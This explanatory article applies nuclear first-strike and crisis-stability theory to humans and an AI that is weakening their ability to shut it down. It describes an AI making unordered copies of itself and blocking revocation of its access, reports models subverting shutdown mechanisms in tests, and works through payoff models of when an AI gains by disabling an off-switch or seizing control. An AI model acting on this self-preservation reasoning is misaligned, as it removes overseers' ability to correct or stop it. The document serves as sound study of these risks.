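# Use-it-or-lose-it instability between humans and an AI that threatens their ability to shut it down

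## What the argument says and what its terms mean

Use-it-or-lose-it instability is an idea from nuclear strategy. If an enemy could destroy all of a country's missiles and bombers in a single strike, the country has a reason to use them while it still can. The enemy knows this, so it has a reason to strike first. Philosophers and scholars of international relations have begun to ask whether people and a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) could end up in the same position. People's main way to punish or stop an AI is to switch it off. If an AI were gradually weakening their ability to do that, both sides might come to think it dangerous to wait.

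Suppose a company has handed most of its computing to one AI system, which allocates the servers, issues access rights, installs updates and runs backups. The engineers keep a procedure for switching it off and check it twice a year. Everything works in the spring, but in the autumn they find that they can no longer cancel some of the AI's access rights, and that a data centre abroad holds a copy of the system that nobody ordered. No harm has followed. The AI may have made the copy to protect itself, or only to keep the service running if a machine fails. The engineers estimate that a shutdown attempt would have a 90% chance of success today and perhaps a 50% chance a year from now. They can act at once, which would stop the company's work for weeks and might destroy a harmless system, or they can wait while their chances fall. If the AI can follow their reasoning, it can either do nothing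 and risk a shutdown attempt now, when the odds are 90%, or act against the engineers before they decide.

### The argument

The argument starts from deterrence, which means discouraging an act by threatening a loss larger than the gain from it. Suppose an AI could try to seize power, and people would respond by shutting it down. An AI with modest goals, such as finishing a research programme that it can complete under human rule, has little to gain from a seizure and a lot to lose in a shutdown. The threat should deter it more easily than it would deter an AI that wants every computer in the world. *Refining MAIM*, a 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, lists what such a threat requires. The analysis concerns states that threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, but much of its list applies here too. The side making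 the threat must be able and willing to carry it out, and the threatened loss must be larger than the gain from the unwanted act.

The threat of shutdown must also depend on how the AI behaves, because an AI that expects to be shut down regardless loses nothing more by misbehaving. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article (Salib and Goldstein 2026), argues that AIs with human-level abilities will be in this position by default, because a company that owns an AI with somewhat wrong goals does better to replace it with one whose goals fit. Deterrence is therefore helped by a high *shutdown capacity*, which is the chance that people would succeed if they tried to switch off, retrain or contain an AI. It is undermined by a high *shutdown rate*, which is the chance, in each period, that people switch off an AI that has not acted against them.

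An AI can erode people's ability to shut it down without planning an attack. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, points out that an AI becomes less exposed to shutdown as it depends less on infrastructure that people control. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention cruder methods, such as spreading copies of itself through the internet or persuading people not to unplug it. From outside, an AI that does these things out of caution looks much like one that is preparing a takeover. People have to decide what to do without knowing which they face, and if they wait, they may lose the shutdown option they were counting on, which gives them a reason to use it now.

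The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to act before they do. Rendall and colleagues describe the result in a few sentences of an article mostly about rivalry between the United States and China. They call it a security dilemma, the international relations term for a situation in which the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe. They write that both sides might want to strike first "even if both preferred to cooperate". Those words describe an assurance game, in which each side prefers peace if it is sure the other won't attack, and prefers to attack if it is not. Salib and Goldstein begin from the harsher prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does.

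Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, derives a similar loop mathematically. If the AI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, a rational policymaker foresees the attempt and shuts the AI down or preempts it, and no stable cooperation exists. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, concludes that because the two sides are vulnerable to each other, the search for ways to keep an AI under control might bring on the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

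Falling shutdown capacity creates this instability only if there is also a *first-strike advantage*, meaning that it is better to strike first than to be struck first. The larger that difference, the stronger the incentive to strike. The AI must also think that people are fairly likely to try to shut it down. If a company would never bear the cost of stopping its own operations, the AI has little reason to hurry, even if the company's engineers talk about a shutdown.

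### The nuclear terms

A side's *retaliatory options* are what it can still do to punish or stop an opponent that has moved against it. A *second strike* is retaliation by forces that have survived the opponent's first attack, as when a submarine fires after the airfields at home have been destroyed. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argues that a country deters an attack only if it could still strike back after being attacked. Wohlstetter was answering a journalist who thought that ten old bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. He wrote that even if each bomber stood at a separate base in a very strong shelter, its chance of surviving would be about one in a million.

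There is a formula for this in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build human-level AI that uses the nuclear standoff as a contrast. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's forces before they can retaliate, D the damage if they do retaliate, and I the cost of mounting the strike. If waiting is safe, striking first pays only when the prize is worth more than

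$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

If D is 100 and I is 1, a first strike that works one time in ten is worth trying only for a prize above 910, while one that works nine times in ten is worth trying for a prize of 13. Greater damage from retaliation raises the prize needed to justify a strike, but by less as the chance of retaliation shrinks.

A *counterforce* attack targets the opponent's retaliatory forces rather than its population or wealth. An example is a missile strike on a missile silo instead of a city. For an AI, the nearest equivalent is disabling the off-switch without harming the engineers.

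*Crisis stability* is a situation in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears that war is near. Two countries that keep all their missiles on hidden submarines can survive a false alarm, because neither could save itself by firing first. The economist Thomas Schelling modelled what happens when this stability is missing and each side's fear increases the other's. Rendall and colleagues observe that worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack even if the worries were unjustified.

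*Preemption* is striking first because an attack seems imminent, as when an air force bombs enemy planes while they fuel on the runway. *Prevention* is striking now because the opponent will probably be stronger later. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and adds that the rising side may foresee such an attack and strike first. In the company's case, the engineers begin with a preventive motive, since they have a forecast but no sign of an attack. The AI's motive would be preemptive if it thought they were about to shut it down. If the engineers then guess that the AI is about to act out of fear of them, they have a preemptive motive too. *Use-it-or-lose-it pressure*, the pull to use a capability now because an opponent may soon destroy it or make it useless, can involve either motive.

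### How well the comparison fits

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. It must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive an attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences and destroy the target. An off-switch must clear similar hurdles. It must not trigger so often that the company abandons it, and it must survive tampering. Someone with authority must give the order, perhaps over a network that the AI runs. The order must then reach every machine, get past any obstacles the AI has set up, and stop every copy. Failure at any of these points can defeat a shutdown, so a switch that works in a laboratory may add little to shutdown capacity.

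| | Nuclear rivals | People and an AI | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces | Missiles, bombers and submarines | People have off-switches and control of electricity and chips; the AI has cyberattacks and the machines it runs | Shutdown may be painless to order; a nuclear launch kills on a vast scale |
| Warning | Radar and satellites detect a launch | People read logs and run tests; the AI may read the engineers' messages | The AI may decide far faster than people can meet |
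| Retaliation | Surviving forces hit the attacker | People switch off, retrain or contain an AI that has moved against them | An AI may have no cities or civilians for people to threaten |
| Survival | Each side hides, hardens or scatters its weapons | People keep a working switch; the AI keeps running somewhere | An AI can copy itself |

Shutdowns are easy to order, which makes the situation less stable. Leaders are slow to launch nuclear weapons, even at an enemy they fear, because they dread the consequences. An engineer who retires a piece of software feels no such dread. Salib and Goldstein add that the company has another reason to act quickly, because it collects the benefits of a shutdown while the risk of the AI's retaliation falls mostly on outsiders. Once an AI has spread, however, stopping it could require drastic measures, and they cite work by Michael Vermeer of RAND on the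 possibility that people would have to shut down the whole internet. Shutdown is therefore easiest when there is the least evidence against the AI, which adds to the pressure to act early.

Copying is a more basic difference from the nuclear case. When a country moves its missiles to submarines, it protects its own second strike without weakening its rival's, so both have less reason to strike first. An AI that places copies where people can't reach them also protects itself, but it takes away people's main way to retaliate, which is to end the AI's operation. Measures that stabilize a nuclear standoff can therefore make this one more dangerous, unless people have some other way to deter an attack.

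Speed matters most for warning of an attack. Goldstein expects that AIs may make decisions in nanoseconds, which would force people to decide quickly too, and people make more errors when they hurry. Goldstein also doubts that the habits that limit wars between humans would carry over to a war with AIs. Those habits depend on the two sides being alike. Each side spares the other's cities, for example, because it has cities of its own. Without similarities like this, the two sides may find no obvious place to stop once fighting starts.

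### Which AI systems the argument covers

The argument applies to an AI that is strong enough to threaten people's ability to shut it down but not certain to win a conflict with them. Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems by power in a similar way. People can reliably control a low-power system, however much its goals conflict with theirs. Salib and Goldstein put present systems in this class because people can turn them off at once. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity and has nothing to fear from trying. A system in the wide range between these, centred on roughly human ability, has some chance of escaping control but would still run a risk by fighting. Strategic reasoning is useful only in this middle range. Deterrence requires opponents of at least comparable power, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne concede in a reply to critics of their paper *AI Survival Stories*,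 and that assumption starts to fail with superintelligent AI.

The band may be wider than one would expect from the AI's ability alone. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed the people who run power grids and make chips would destroy the system it runs on. Much of what those people know is unwritten, and the AI could not be confident of replacing them without testing every link of the supply chain. An AI could therefore be smarter than any person and still be unsure of winning. The same dependence gives people a way to retaliate without using the off-switch, though a poor one if it means cutting off their own electricity.

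To meet the condition, the AI must have power, care about something that shutdown would interrupt, and plan around what people will do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) contends that existing arguments for shutdown resistance, both informal and formal, need substantial further assumptions and evidence. If that is right, an AI could know that its operators were about to shut it down and have no reason to stop them. Mutual fear would then be dangerous mainly because humans might shut the AI down needlessly.

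### What kinds of evidence exist

No human-AI crisis of this sort has happened, so nobody has observed the mechanism directly. Goldstein makes the same point about war between AIs and people, which will have no track record to learn from until the first one occurs. The available evidence includes game-theoretic models, which show what follows from assumed payoffs. It also includes the nuclear record and laboratory experiments, which show how people behave when their forces are vulnerable, but only against human opponents.

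Tests of AI models come closer to the AI's side of the situation. Potapov cites a finding that some leading language models, placed in simple settings with a task unfinished, occasionally subvert a shutdown mechanism, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) aims to turn any recorded run of an AI agent into a shutdown test. Such tests don't include a human opponent who is losing the power to stop the model. The last source is the record of companies and governments that have halted or withdrawn AI systems, which shows how fast people can act when, as far as anyone knows, the system is not trying to act first.

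## Why vulnerable retaliatory forces tempt both sides to strike first

In the late 1950s Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force, thought that deterrence depended on being able to use nuclear weapons after an attack, not just on having them. Most people who wrote about nuclear war at the time believed that the two superpowers already deterred each other, because both had hydrogen bombs and an attack by either would be suicidal. But a bomber parked on an open airfield is very useful for striking first and adds very little to a country's ability to strike back, because a single old atomic bomb could destroy a great many modern jets and missiles on the ground.

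The American bomber force was more exposed than many people thought. Wohlstetter argued that a Soviet attack would have to hit fewer than 40 bases. The columnist Joseph Alsop had written that it would have to hit 400, in the NATO countries, almost at once. According to testimony to Congress in 1956, the average bomber flew 31 hours a month, about 4% of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs. Many people believed that a third of the bombers were in the air and ready to fight at any moment. Spreading the bombers over more bases would help only up to a point, because building and running an extra base cost the United States far more than delivering one more weapon cost the Soviet Union.

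The attacker also chooses when to strike, and can study the defender's forces until it finds a weak moment. Wohlstetter pointed out that American ignorance of the number and accuracy of Soviet missiles would not deter the Soviets, although some commentators took comfort from how little the West knew.

A vulnerable retaliatory force fails to deter the enemy and also frightens it. Bombers that can't survive an attack are useful only if they take off before it hits, and the enemy can work that out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) warned that a country with too great a capacity for surprise attack might provoke the strike it feared, because its opponent would be anxious not to lose its own weapons on the ground.

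### Fear of the other side's fear

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether the fear of being attacked first could reinforce itself. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks that he is about to, and so on. A temptation to attack that is too small to matter by itself might grow with each round of guessing until one of them fires.

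Schelling first tried to write this down as a series of probabilities. Let P₁ be the chance that the other side simply wants to attack, P₂ the chance that it thinks I want to attack, P₃ the chance that it thinks I think it wants to, and so on. The total chance of an attack would then be

$$1-(1-P_1)(1-P_2)(1-P_3)\cdots$$

If each of these chances were only 10%, five of them would together give a 41% chance of attack. Schelling rejected the formula because none of its terms follows from the one before. Each probability is a separate guess, and one could keep adding more indefinitely. To find out whether fear compounds, he needed a model that derived each side's expectations from the other's situation, and that requires knowing when an attack is worth making.

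### When striking beats waiting

The decision depends on four payoffs and one probability. Let V be a side's payoff if peace continues, F its payoff if it strikes first, S its payoff if the enemy strikes first, and M its payoff if both strike at the same time. Let a be the chance that the enemy strikes now. Striking is better than waiting when

$$(1-a)F + aM > (1-a)V + aS$$

which rearranges to

$$a > \frac{V-F}{(V-F)+(M-S)}$$

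V − F is how much a side loses by attacking an enemy who was going to hold back. M − S is how much it loses by holding back when the enemy attacks. Schelling gives an equivalent condition in a footnote, as a ratio of these two losses.

The formula assumes that V is greater than F and M is greater than S. If F is greater than V, a side does better by attacking even a peaceful opponent, and if M is also greater than S, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If V is greater than F but M is no better than S, a side gains nothing by striking at the same time as its opponent, so it has no reason to hurry.

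The table works through two cases in arbitrary units. Nobody wants war in either of them.

| | Vulnerable forces | Secure forces |
|---|---|---|
| Peace (V) | 0 | 0 |
| Striking first (F) | −20 | −90 |
| Both striking at once (M) | −60 | −95 |
| The enemy striking first (S) | −100 | −100 |
| Cost of a needless attack (V − F) | 20 | 90 |
| Cost of failing to attack (M − S) | 40 | 5 |
| Chance of enemy attack that justifies striking | 1/3 | about 0.95 |

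Suppose that in a crisis each side puts the chance of an enemy attack at 40%. With vulnerable forces, striking has an expected payoff of −36 and waiting −40, so even a leader who would much prefer peace should attack. With secure forces, the expected payoff of striking falls to −92 while that of waiting stays at −40, so a leader should wait unless almost certain that missiles are coming.

One side's vulnerability is enough to lower both sides' thresholds, so that each needs less evidence of an attack before striking looks like the smaller risk. If American bombers sit on open airfields, the Soviet Union can destroy them in a first strike and escape most of the retaliation, which raises F for the Soviet Union. The United States loses those bombers if it waits too long, which widens the gap between M and S for the United States.

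Ellsberg (1960), another RAND economist, made this link between vulnerability and the threshold explicit in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. He called the threshold the "critical risk". His formula is a little simpler because it assumes that a strike is worth the same whether or not the enemy is launching at that moment. With the payoffs in the table, it gives critical risks of 0.2 and 0.9. If the critical risk is low, he argued, even a highly ambiguous warning could make an attack look rational, and every warning system occasionally produces such warnings.

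Ellsberg applied the idea to a proposal to put unprotected, slow-firing American missiles in Europe. He thought they would only slightly increase the damage the Soviet Union would suffer if it attacked, which was the usual argument for them, because a well-planned Soviet strike would destroy most of them. They would be far more useful in an American first strike. The Soviet Union would therefore have more to lose by waiting and the United States more to gain by attacking, so the critical risk would be lower for both sides. Missile submarines and hardened missiles have the opposite effect, as long as they do little to improve their owner's first strike.

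Schelling (2005; first published in 1960) concluded in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* that weapons able to hurt civilians but not to find the enemy's missiles are safer for both sides than accurate weapons aimed at military targets, because they give neither side a reason to strike first. This conclusion shocked many supporters of disarmament. More accurate missiles increase the incentive to strike first, and accuracy has improved a great deal since 1960.

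### Whether fear compounds

The strike condition takes a, the probability that the enemy attacks, as given, but a depends partly on what the enemy expects. Schelling used a game to test whether two rational players would raise each other's expectations of attack. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and suffering a surprise attack −0.5. With these payoffs, the strike condition implies that a player does better by attacking when a is above 0.5. Schelling then gave each player a known chance of attacking against its better judgment, through madness, error or a technical fault.

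If that chance is 20% for both players, a plan to hold back is worth 0.64 to each and a plan to attack is worth 0.4, so both plan to hold back. Each can see that the other will do the same, so the chance stays at 20%. If the chance is 80% for both, a plan to hold back is worth 0.04 and a plan to attack is worth 0.1, so both attack. Schelling found that mutual fear either added nothing to the probability of war or made war certain, and he found no values at which it turned a small probability into a moderately larger one. He got the same result when the players took turns and each looked ahead to the other's later moves.

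This result is weaker than the burglar story suggests, but still worrying. The risk that starts the war can come from outside the players' calculations, from accident or madness, and near the threshold a small increase in that risk can turn peace into certain war. Vulnerable forces lower the threshold, so a smaller risk is enough to start a war.

In one variation, player C has a 60% chance of attacking irrationally and player R has a 20% chance. R's best plan is to attack in self-defence. C foresees this and attacks too, and both end up with 0. If R couldn't surprise C, attacking would gain R nothing, while waiting would be worth 0.08. R would wait, C would know it, and both would be better off. Schelling compared the players to business partners with separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

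He did find ways to bring back the gradual spiral. Two frightened people can make each other more nervous, and a nervous person may shoot without deciding to. A committee that votes on war may become somewhat more likely to approve an attack as its members grow more afraid. He analyzed at length the case of a warning system that makes mistakes.

*Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) reports that by October 1957 the US Air Force was placing up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained of reports that American bombers had taken off in response to meteorites and birds on radar. He imagined Soviet bombers taking off at the same time and the two fleets meeting over the Arctic, each mistaking the other for an attack.

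In Schelling's model, each side chooses how sensitive to make its warning system. A more sensitive system catches more real attacks but also launches bombers more often in response to false alarms, such as seagulls. When one side thinks an attack has become more likely, it makes its system more sensitive, which raises the chance that it will attack by mistake. The other side sees that it is now in more danger and does the same.

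Whether this settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side raises its own chance of a mistaken attack by half a percentage point for every point the other's chance rises. If something independently pushes one side's chance up by 3 points, the reactions bring that side's total rise to 4 points and then stop. If each side instead reacts with 1.2 points for every point, each increase is larger than the last. In general, the process settles only if the product of the two reactions is less than 1. Schelling added that a side may react less, or even become more cautious, if its enemy's better warning system also makes the enemy harder to surprise.

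The model's spiral depends on a strong assumption that each side responds to the other's present setting as though it will stay fixed, even while watching it change. Wilson traces this approach to Schelling's training as an economist, when he built models of how national income and spending adjust to each other. According to Wilson, Schelling turned to it because the game between two rational players had failed to produce the spiral. Schelling therefore showed that governments that react without looking ahead can fall into a spiral of fear, but not that foresighted governments must. He also had no measurements of how strongly real governments react.

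Foresight doesn't remove the danger completely. Schelling also considered two sides that understand each other's technology but can't observe each other's settings. They can settle at the same point as in the reacting model, with warning systems more sensitive than is good for either of them. If both sides were equally likely to attack deliberately and had to have identical systems, both would be better off with no warning system at all. An agreement of that kind would be hard to enforce while the systems remain in use, because outsiders can't inspect the orders and judgment that determine how long an officer will wait to be sure.

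### How a first-strike advantage closes off bargains

Two governments that fear each other could still try to settle their dispute. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) worked out when a settlement is possible despite a first-strike advantage. Suppose that states A and B are dividing something worth 1, that the winner of a war would take all of it, and that each state would lose 0.1 by fighting, even if it won. If A would win 55% of the time whichever state attacked first, A expects 0.45 from a war and B expects 0.35. Any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.65 is then at least as good as war for both.

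Now suppose that A wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first but only 0.4 if B does. By attacking, A can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so it will accept no less than that. B wins with probability 0.6 if it attacks first, and after its costs it can expect 0.5, so it won't let A have more than 0.5. No division satisfies both. Writing $p_f$ for A's chance of winning when it strikes first, $p_s$ for its chance when it strikes second, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ for the costs, this happens whenever

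$$p_f - p_s > c_A + c_B$$

Here the gap is 0.3 and the costs add up to 0.2.

Both states would still prefer an even split to a war in which they attacked at the same time, but neither can be trusted to keep the agreement. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce it, a promise to leave each other alone is worth little. Repeated dealings don't help either, because a gunslinger who is betrayed may not live to retaliate.

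The expected losses from nuclear war provide some protection. If each side would lose more than half the value of what was at stake, no first-strike advantage could be large enough to eliminate the bargaining range, because the gap in winning chances can't exceed 1. But a strike that destroyed most of the enemy's retaliatory force would weaken that protection by reducing the attacker's losses, while also raising its odds of winning. Powell (2006) attributes preemptive and preventive war to the same problem, a large and rapid shift in power that neither side can promise not to exploit. A disarming strike would cause such a shift within hours.

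Fearon doubted that the extreme case had ever caused a war. European leaders in 1914 greatly overrated the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before July. First-strike concerns appeared only late in the crisis, and leaders weighed them against the political cost of looking like the aggressor. Fearon thought it more plausible that a first-strike advantage leaves fewer acceptable settlements and so makes other causes of war more dangerous. In his interpretation, a few moves meant to signal resolve were enough to commit both sides in 1914. Goldstein has since applied the same bargaining model to AI.

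He also doubted that an assurance game would lead to war, because he thought two governments in that position could simply talk to each other. But elsewhere in the article he explains why talk is often worthless. A state planning a surprise attack wants to hide it, so it will offer the same reassurances as one that wants peace. Talking is enough only if each side already knows that the other prefers peace to a successful surprise attack.

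### Backing down

The payoffs used so far cover only striking and waiting. A leader who expects war can often give way on the issue that caused the crisis instead. Powell's *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989) bases its objection on this option and identifies four general conditions under which a crisis is completely stable even though striking first has advantages. Powell concluded that strategists had paid too much attention to these advantages, which are only one of several interacting factors.

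For the vulnerable forces in the table, if the chance of an enemy attack is 50%, striking is worth −40 and waiting −50. If the leader could end the crisis with a concession worth −30, conceding would be better than either. If the enemy would also rather concede than launch, neither side has much reason to expect an attack, and the fear that was pushing them toward war disappears. Leaders may also avoid getting into such crises. In the model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024), an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely.

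But a concession must make the leader safe. In the same example, conceding is better than striking only if the chance that the enemy attacks anyway, after getting what it wanted, is below one in seven. A government whose weapons remain exposed may find it hard to be that confident, especially if the concession weakens it further. Conceding also doesn't protect anyone from an attack that the enemy's leaders didn't order, or one that they ordered because of a false alarm.

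Powell's later paper, *Stability and the lack of control* (2009), shows how much stability depends on the conditions by relaxing the assumption that there are only two nuclear superpowers. With M superpowers, the crisis remains completely stable if the chance of war needed to justify a first strike is above (M − 1)/M, which is two-thirds for three powers. The secure forces in the table easily meet this condition. The vulnerable ones don't, so the result no longer rules out war in their case, though it doesn't predict war either.

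Governments may also maintain the risk of attack on purpose. Wagner (1991), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First*, modelled rivals that lack full information about each other. In these models, a state uses counterforce weapons to convince its opponent that it might attack as a last resort. This can be rational and can help protect allies. But it works by keeping the perceived chance of attack above zero, and an opponent with vulnerable forces doesn't need that chance to rise very far before it has a reason to strike.

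Powell and Schelling may both be right, but about different crises. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) distinguishes crises by how strong the incentives for first use are and by how far leaders can control escalation. Backing down is a good way out when leaders are in control and neither side gains much by striking first, but it is less reliable when weapons are vulnerable and events move too fast for leaders' orders to keep up.

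### The historical objection

Schelling and his colleagues had two historical cases in mind, Pearl Harbor and the outbreak of the First World War. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2026), Gavin argues that they misread both. The Japanese attack surprised the American navy, but both governments already understood that war was very likely, because the Roosevelt administration had demanded that Japan leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and give up its conquests in China and Southeast Asia. Most historians now think the First World War resulted from deliberate political choices, not from mobilization timetables that ran out of control. Gavin concludes that there is little historical evidence that accidents, surprise attacks or military pressures have been the main causes of modern wars.

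This criticism weakens the claim that weapons by themselves drive countries into war. It matters less for the strike condition, which accounts for politics through V, the value of continued peace. Ellsberg noted that V can fall after a defeat in a limited war, the loss of an ally or an uprising at home. If V drops from 0 to −15 for the side with vulnerable forces, that side's threshold falls from 1/3 to 1/9. If V drops below −20, that side prefers to attack whatever it expects the enemy to do. Japan's leaders in 1941 may have been close to that position. The same weapons can be much more dangerous in one political situation than in another, so counting missiles is a poor way to predict a war.

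Gavin also objects that strategists never agreed on what "strategic stability" meant, and that it was incompatible with another of their goals, defending distant allies. The United States had promised to protect West Berlin, among others, but could not hold the city with conventional forces. To make its promise believable, it had to threaten the nuclear war that stability was supposed to make unthinkable. Schelling worked both on stability and on how to make such threats believable. In a memo that President Kennedy read during the Berlin crisis of 1961, he advised that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to raise the level of risk for the Soviet Union rather than to win the battle.

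Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later objected that if the Americans fired three weapons to make a point, the Soviets might answer with six, and the Americans with twelve. Sooner or later, he said, somebody would decide to use the advantages of a first strike.

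## What game-theoretic models of humans and AI have found

Salib and Goldstein have assigned payoffs to people and AI so that they could apply Schelling's condition for striking first, and so has Saklakov. Goldstein has also looked at why the two sides might fail to negotiate a way to avoid conflict. In all of this work, fear of the other side matters only if peace is worth more than a successful surprise attack.

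### An attack that always pays

Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players who each choose once between attacking the other and ignoring it. An attack is anything that would keep the other player from pursuing its goals. Human attacks include shutting the AI down, retraining it and taking total control of it. A player who ignores the other pursues its own projects. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025), Salib suggested that in this kind of peace, AIs with different goals from ours might go off and collect their own resources, perhaps on Jupiter.

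The payoffs are as follows, with the humans' payoff first.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI is going to leave people alone, they get 3,000 by ignoring it and 5,000 by attacking. If it is going to attack, they get nothing by ignoring it and 1,000 by attacking. Attacking is better for people either way, and the AI faces the same payoffs. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

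These numbers rest on four assumptions. A successful attacker takes over resources that the loser would have used. Attacks have costs, including collateral damage and the risk of a counterattack. Attacking is better than having to defend. Two simultaneous attacks destroy more than one does. Salib and Goldstein write that the exact figures don't matter, only how they compare with one another.

The four assumptions don't determine whether a surprise attack is worth more than peace. Suppose a war would damage so many power stations and data centres that a successful attacker ended up with 2,500 instead of 5,000. The attacker would still capture the loser's resources, attacking would still be better than defending, and mutual attack would still do the most damage. But peace would now be worth more than a surprise attack, and each side should attack only if it thought the other was more than one-third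 likely to attack. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if we also assume that a successful attacker captures more than it loses in the war.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the situation could be an assurance game. It could also be a game of chicken, in which a player under attack does better to give way than to fight. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it applies to many situations without law and is the hardest of these games to escape. Its difficulty makes it a good test of a remedy but isn't evidence that people and AIs will face those payoffs.

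Their case is stronger for the company that owns the AI. The company is better off replacing an AI that has the wrong goals, and it has a legal right to delete it. Salib told Filan that, under the law, what everyone else does in effect depends on the owner's payoffs. The company might prefer to attack even when humanity as a whole would prefer peace.

In this model, the possibility of a second strike makes attacks more violent, because an opponent that survives could regroup and hit back. For example, an AI that killed one chief executive to prevent a shutdown would face reprisals from many more people. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein concede that attackers might not need to go all out if neither side could credibly threaten a devastating second strike. The prospect of retaliation also makes attacking less attractive. Salib and Goldstein point out that even an off-switch that worked only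 some of the time would reduce what an AI could expect to gain from war.

In the model, if human retaliation would leave the AI with nothing and worked more than 40% of the time, the AI could expect less from a surprise attack than the 3,000 it would get from peace, so it would prefer peace. War would still break out if the company faced the original payoffs, because the company would attack anyway. The AI would know this and would fight, since it would get 1,000 by fighting and nothing by waiting. Deterring the AI therefore keeps the peace only if the people who control the off-switch also have a reason not to use it.

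Filan pointed out, and Salib agreed, that the dilemma disappears if one side knows it can win. An AI that expected more than 3,000 even from open war would not be giving up a better outcome by fighting.

### An AI that can remove the threat of shutdown

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, peace means that the AI keeps working under human control and may be switched off at any time. This is closer to the present arrangement than two sides that ignore each other. The AI earns a reward r at each step while it is running and nothing after a shutdown. The shutdown rate, p, is the same at every step. The discount factor g is the weight the AI gives to a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. At g = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. Cooperating indefinitely is worth

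$$\frac{r}{1-g(1-p)}$$

The AI can instead confront people, for example by disabling the off-switch. It pays a cost C once, and from the next step on it collects its reward with no further risk of shutdown. Confronting is worth

$$-C+\frac{gr}{1-g}$$

With a reward of r = 1 per step, a discount factor of g = 0.99 and a p = 0.01 chance of shutdown at each step, cooperating is worth 50.25 to the AI and confronting is worth 99 − C, where C is the AI's loss from confronting humans. The AI gains by confronting if C is below 48.75, or roughly the reward from 49 steps of work. If the chance of shutdown rises to 5% per step, cooperating is worth 16.8 and the AI gains by confronting if C is below about 82.

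| Shutdown rate per step | Value of cooperating | Confronting pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Never pays |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 |
| 1% | 50.25 | 48.75 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 82.2 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 89.8 |

Most of the increase in the threshold happens at low shutdown rates. An AI that faces no risk of shutdown wouldn't confront people even if it risked no other loss, because it would lose a step's reward. At a 1% risk, it would give up almost half the value of permanent freedom to confront them. Raising the risk from 5% to 10% adds less than 8 to the threshold. If the model is right, a company that only occasionally retires its AIs gives them much of the incentive to confront people that they would have at a far higher shutdown rate.

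These figures show the direction of the effect but not its size, because the model doesn't specify how long a step lasts. A 1% chance of shutdown per step means about an 11% chance over a year if each step is a month, and about 41% if each step is a week.

Saklakov also states that almost any misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals give no weight to human control, would eventually remove the risk of shutdown. This claim draws on a theorem by Turner and colleagues about agents with randomly chosen goals. The thresholds in Saklakov's own model support a weaker conclusion. At g = 0.5, for instance, the AI leaves the off-switch alone even if confronting carries no added penalty and it has a 50% chance of being shut down at every step, because it gives future reward too little weight to give up one step's reward.

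The model then adds a human player, who can trust the AI or preempt it by shutting it down. The AI can cooperate or fight, and each side knows the other's payoffs. Under Saklakov's theorem, no stable peace exists if the AI loses nothing by confronting people who trust it. Peace can last if the AI would lose by confronting them, because it then has no reason to fight and people have no reason to switch off something useful. With the figures above, the AI loses by confronting only if the cost is more than 48.75.

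Saklakov concludes that conflict is inevitable whenever the AI loses nothing by confronting people, but this depends on a payoff that the model leaves vague. An AI that submits to a shutdown gets 0, and one that fights people who are already shutting it down gets a "low" payoff, which could be above or below 0. If it is below 0, the AI does best to submit to people who preempt and exploit people who trust it, while people do best to trust an AI that cooperates and preempt one that fights. Peace is still insecure in that case, but conflict isn't inevitable, because no pair of fixed choices is stable and each side has to choose unpredictably.

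The model also assumes that a confrontation always succeeds. The AI weighs what it would lose by taking control but not the risk of failing, so confrontation looks better to it than it would to an AI that could fail.

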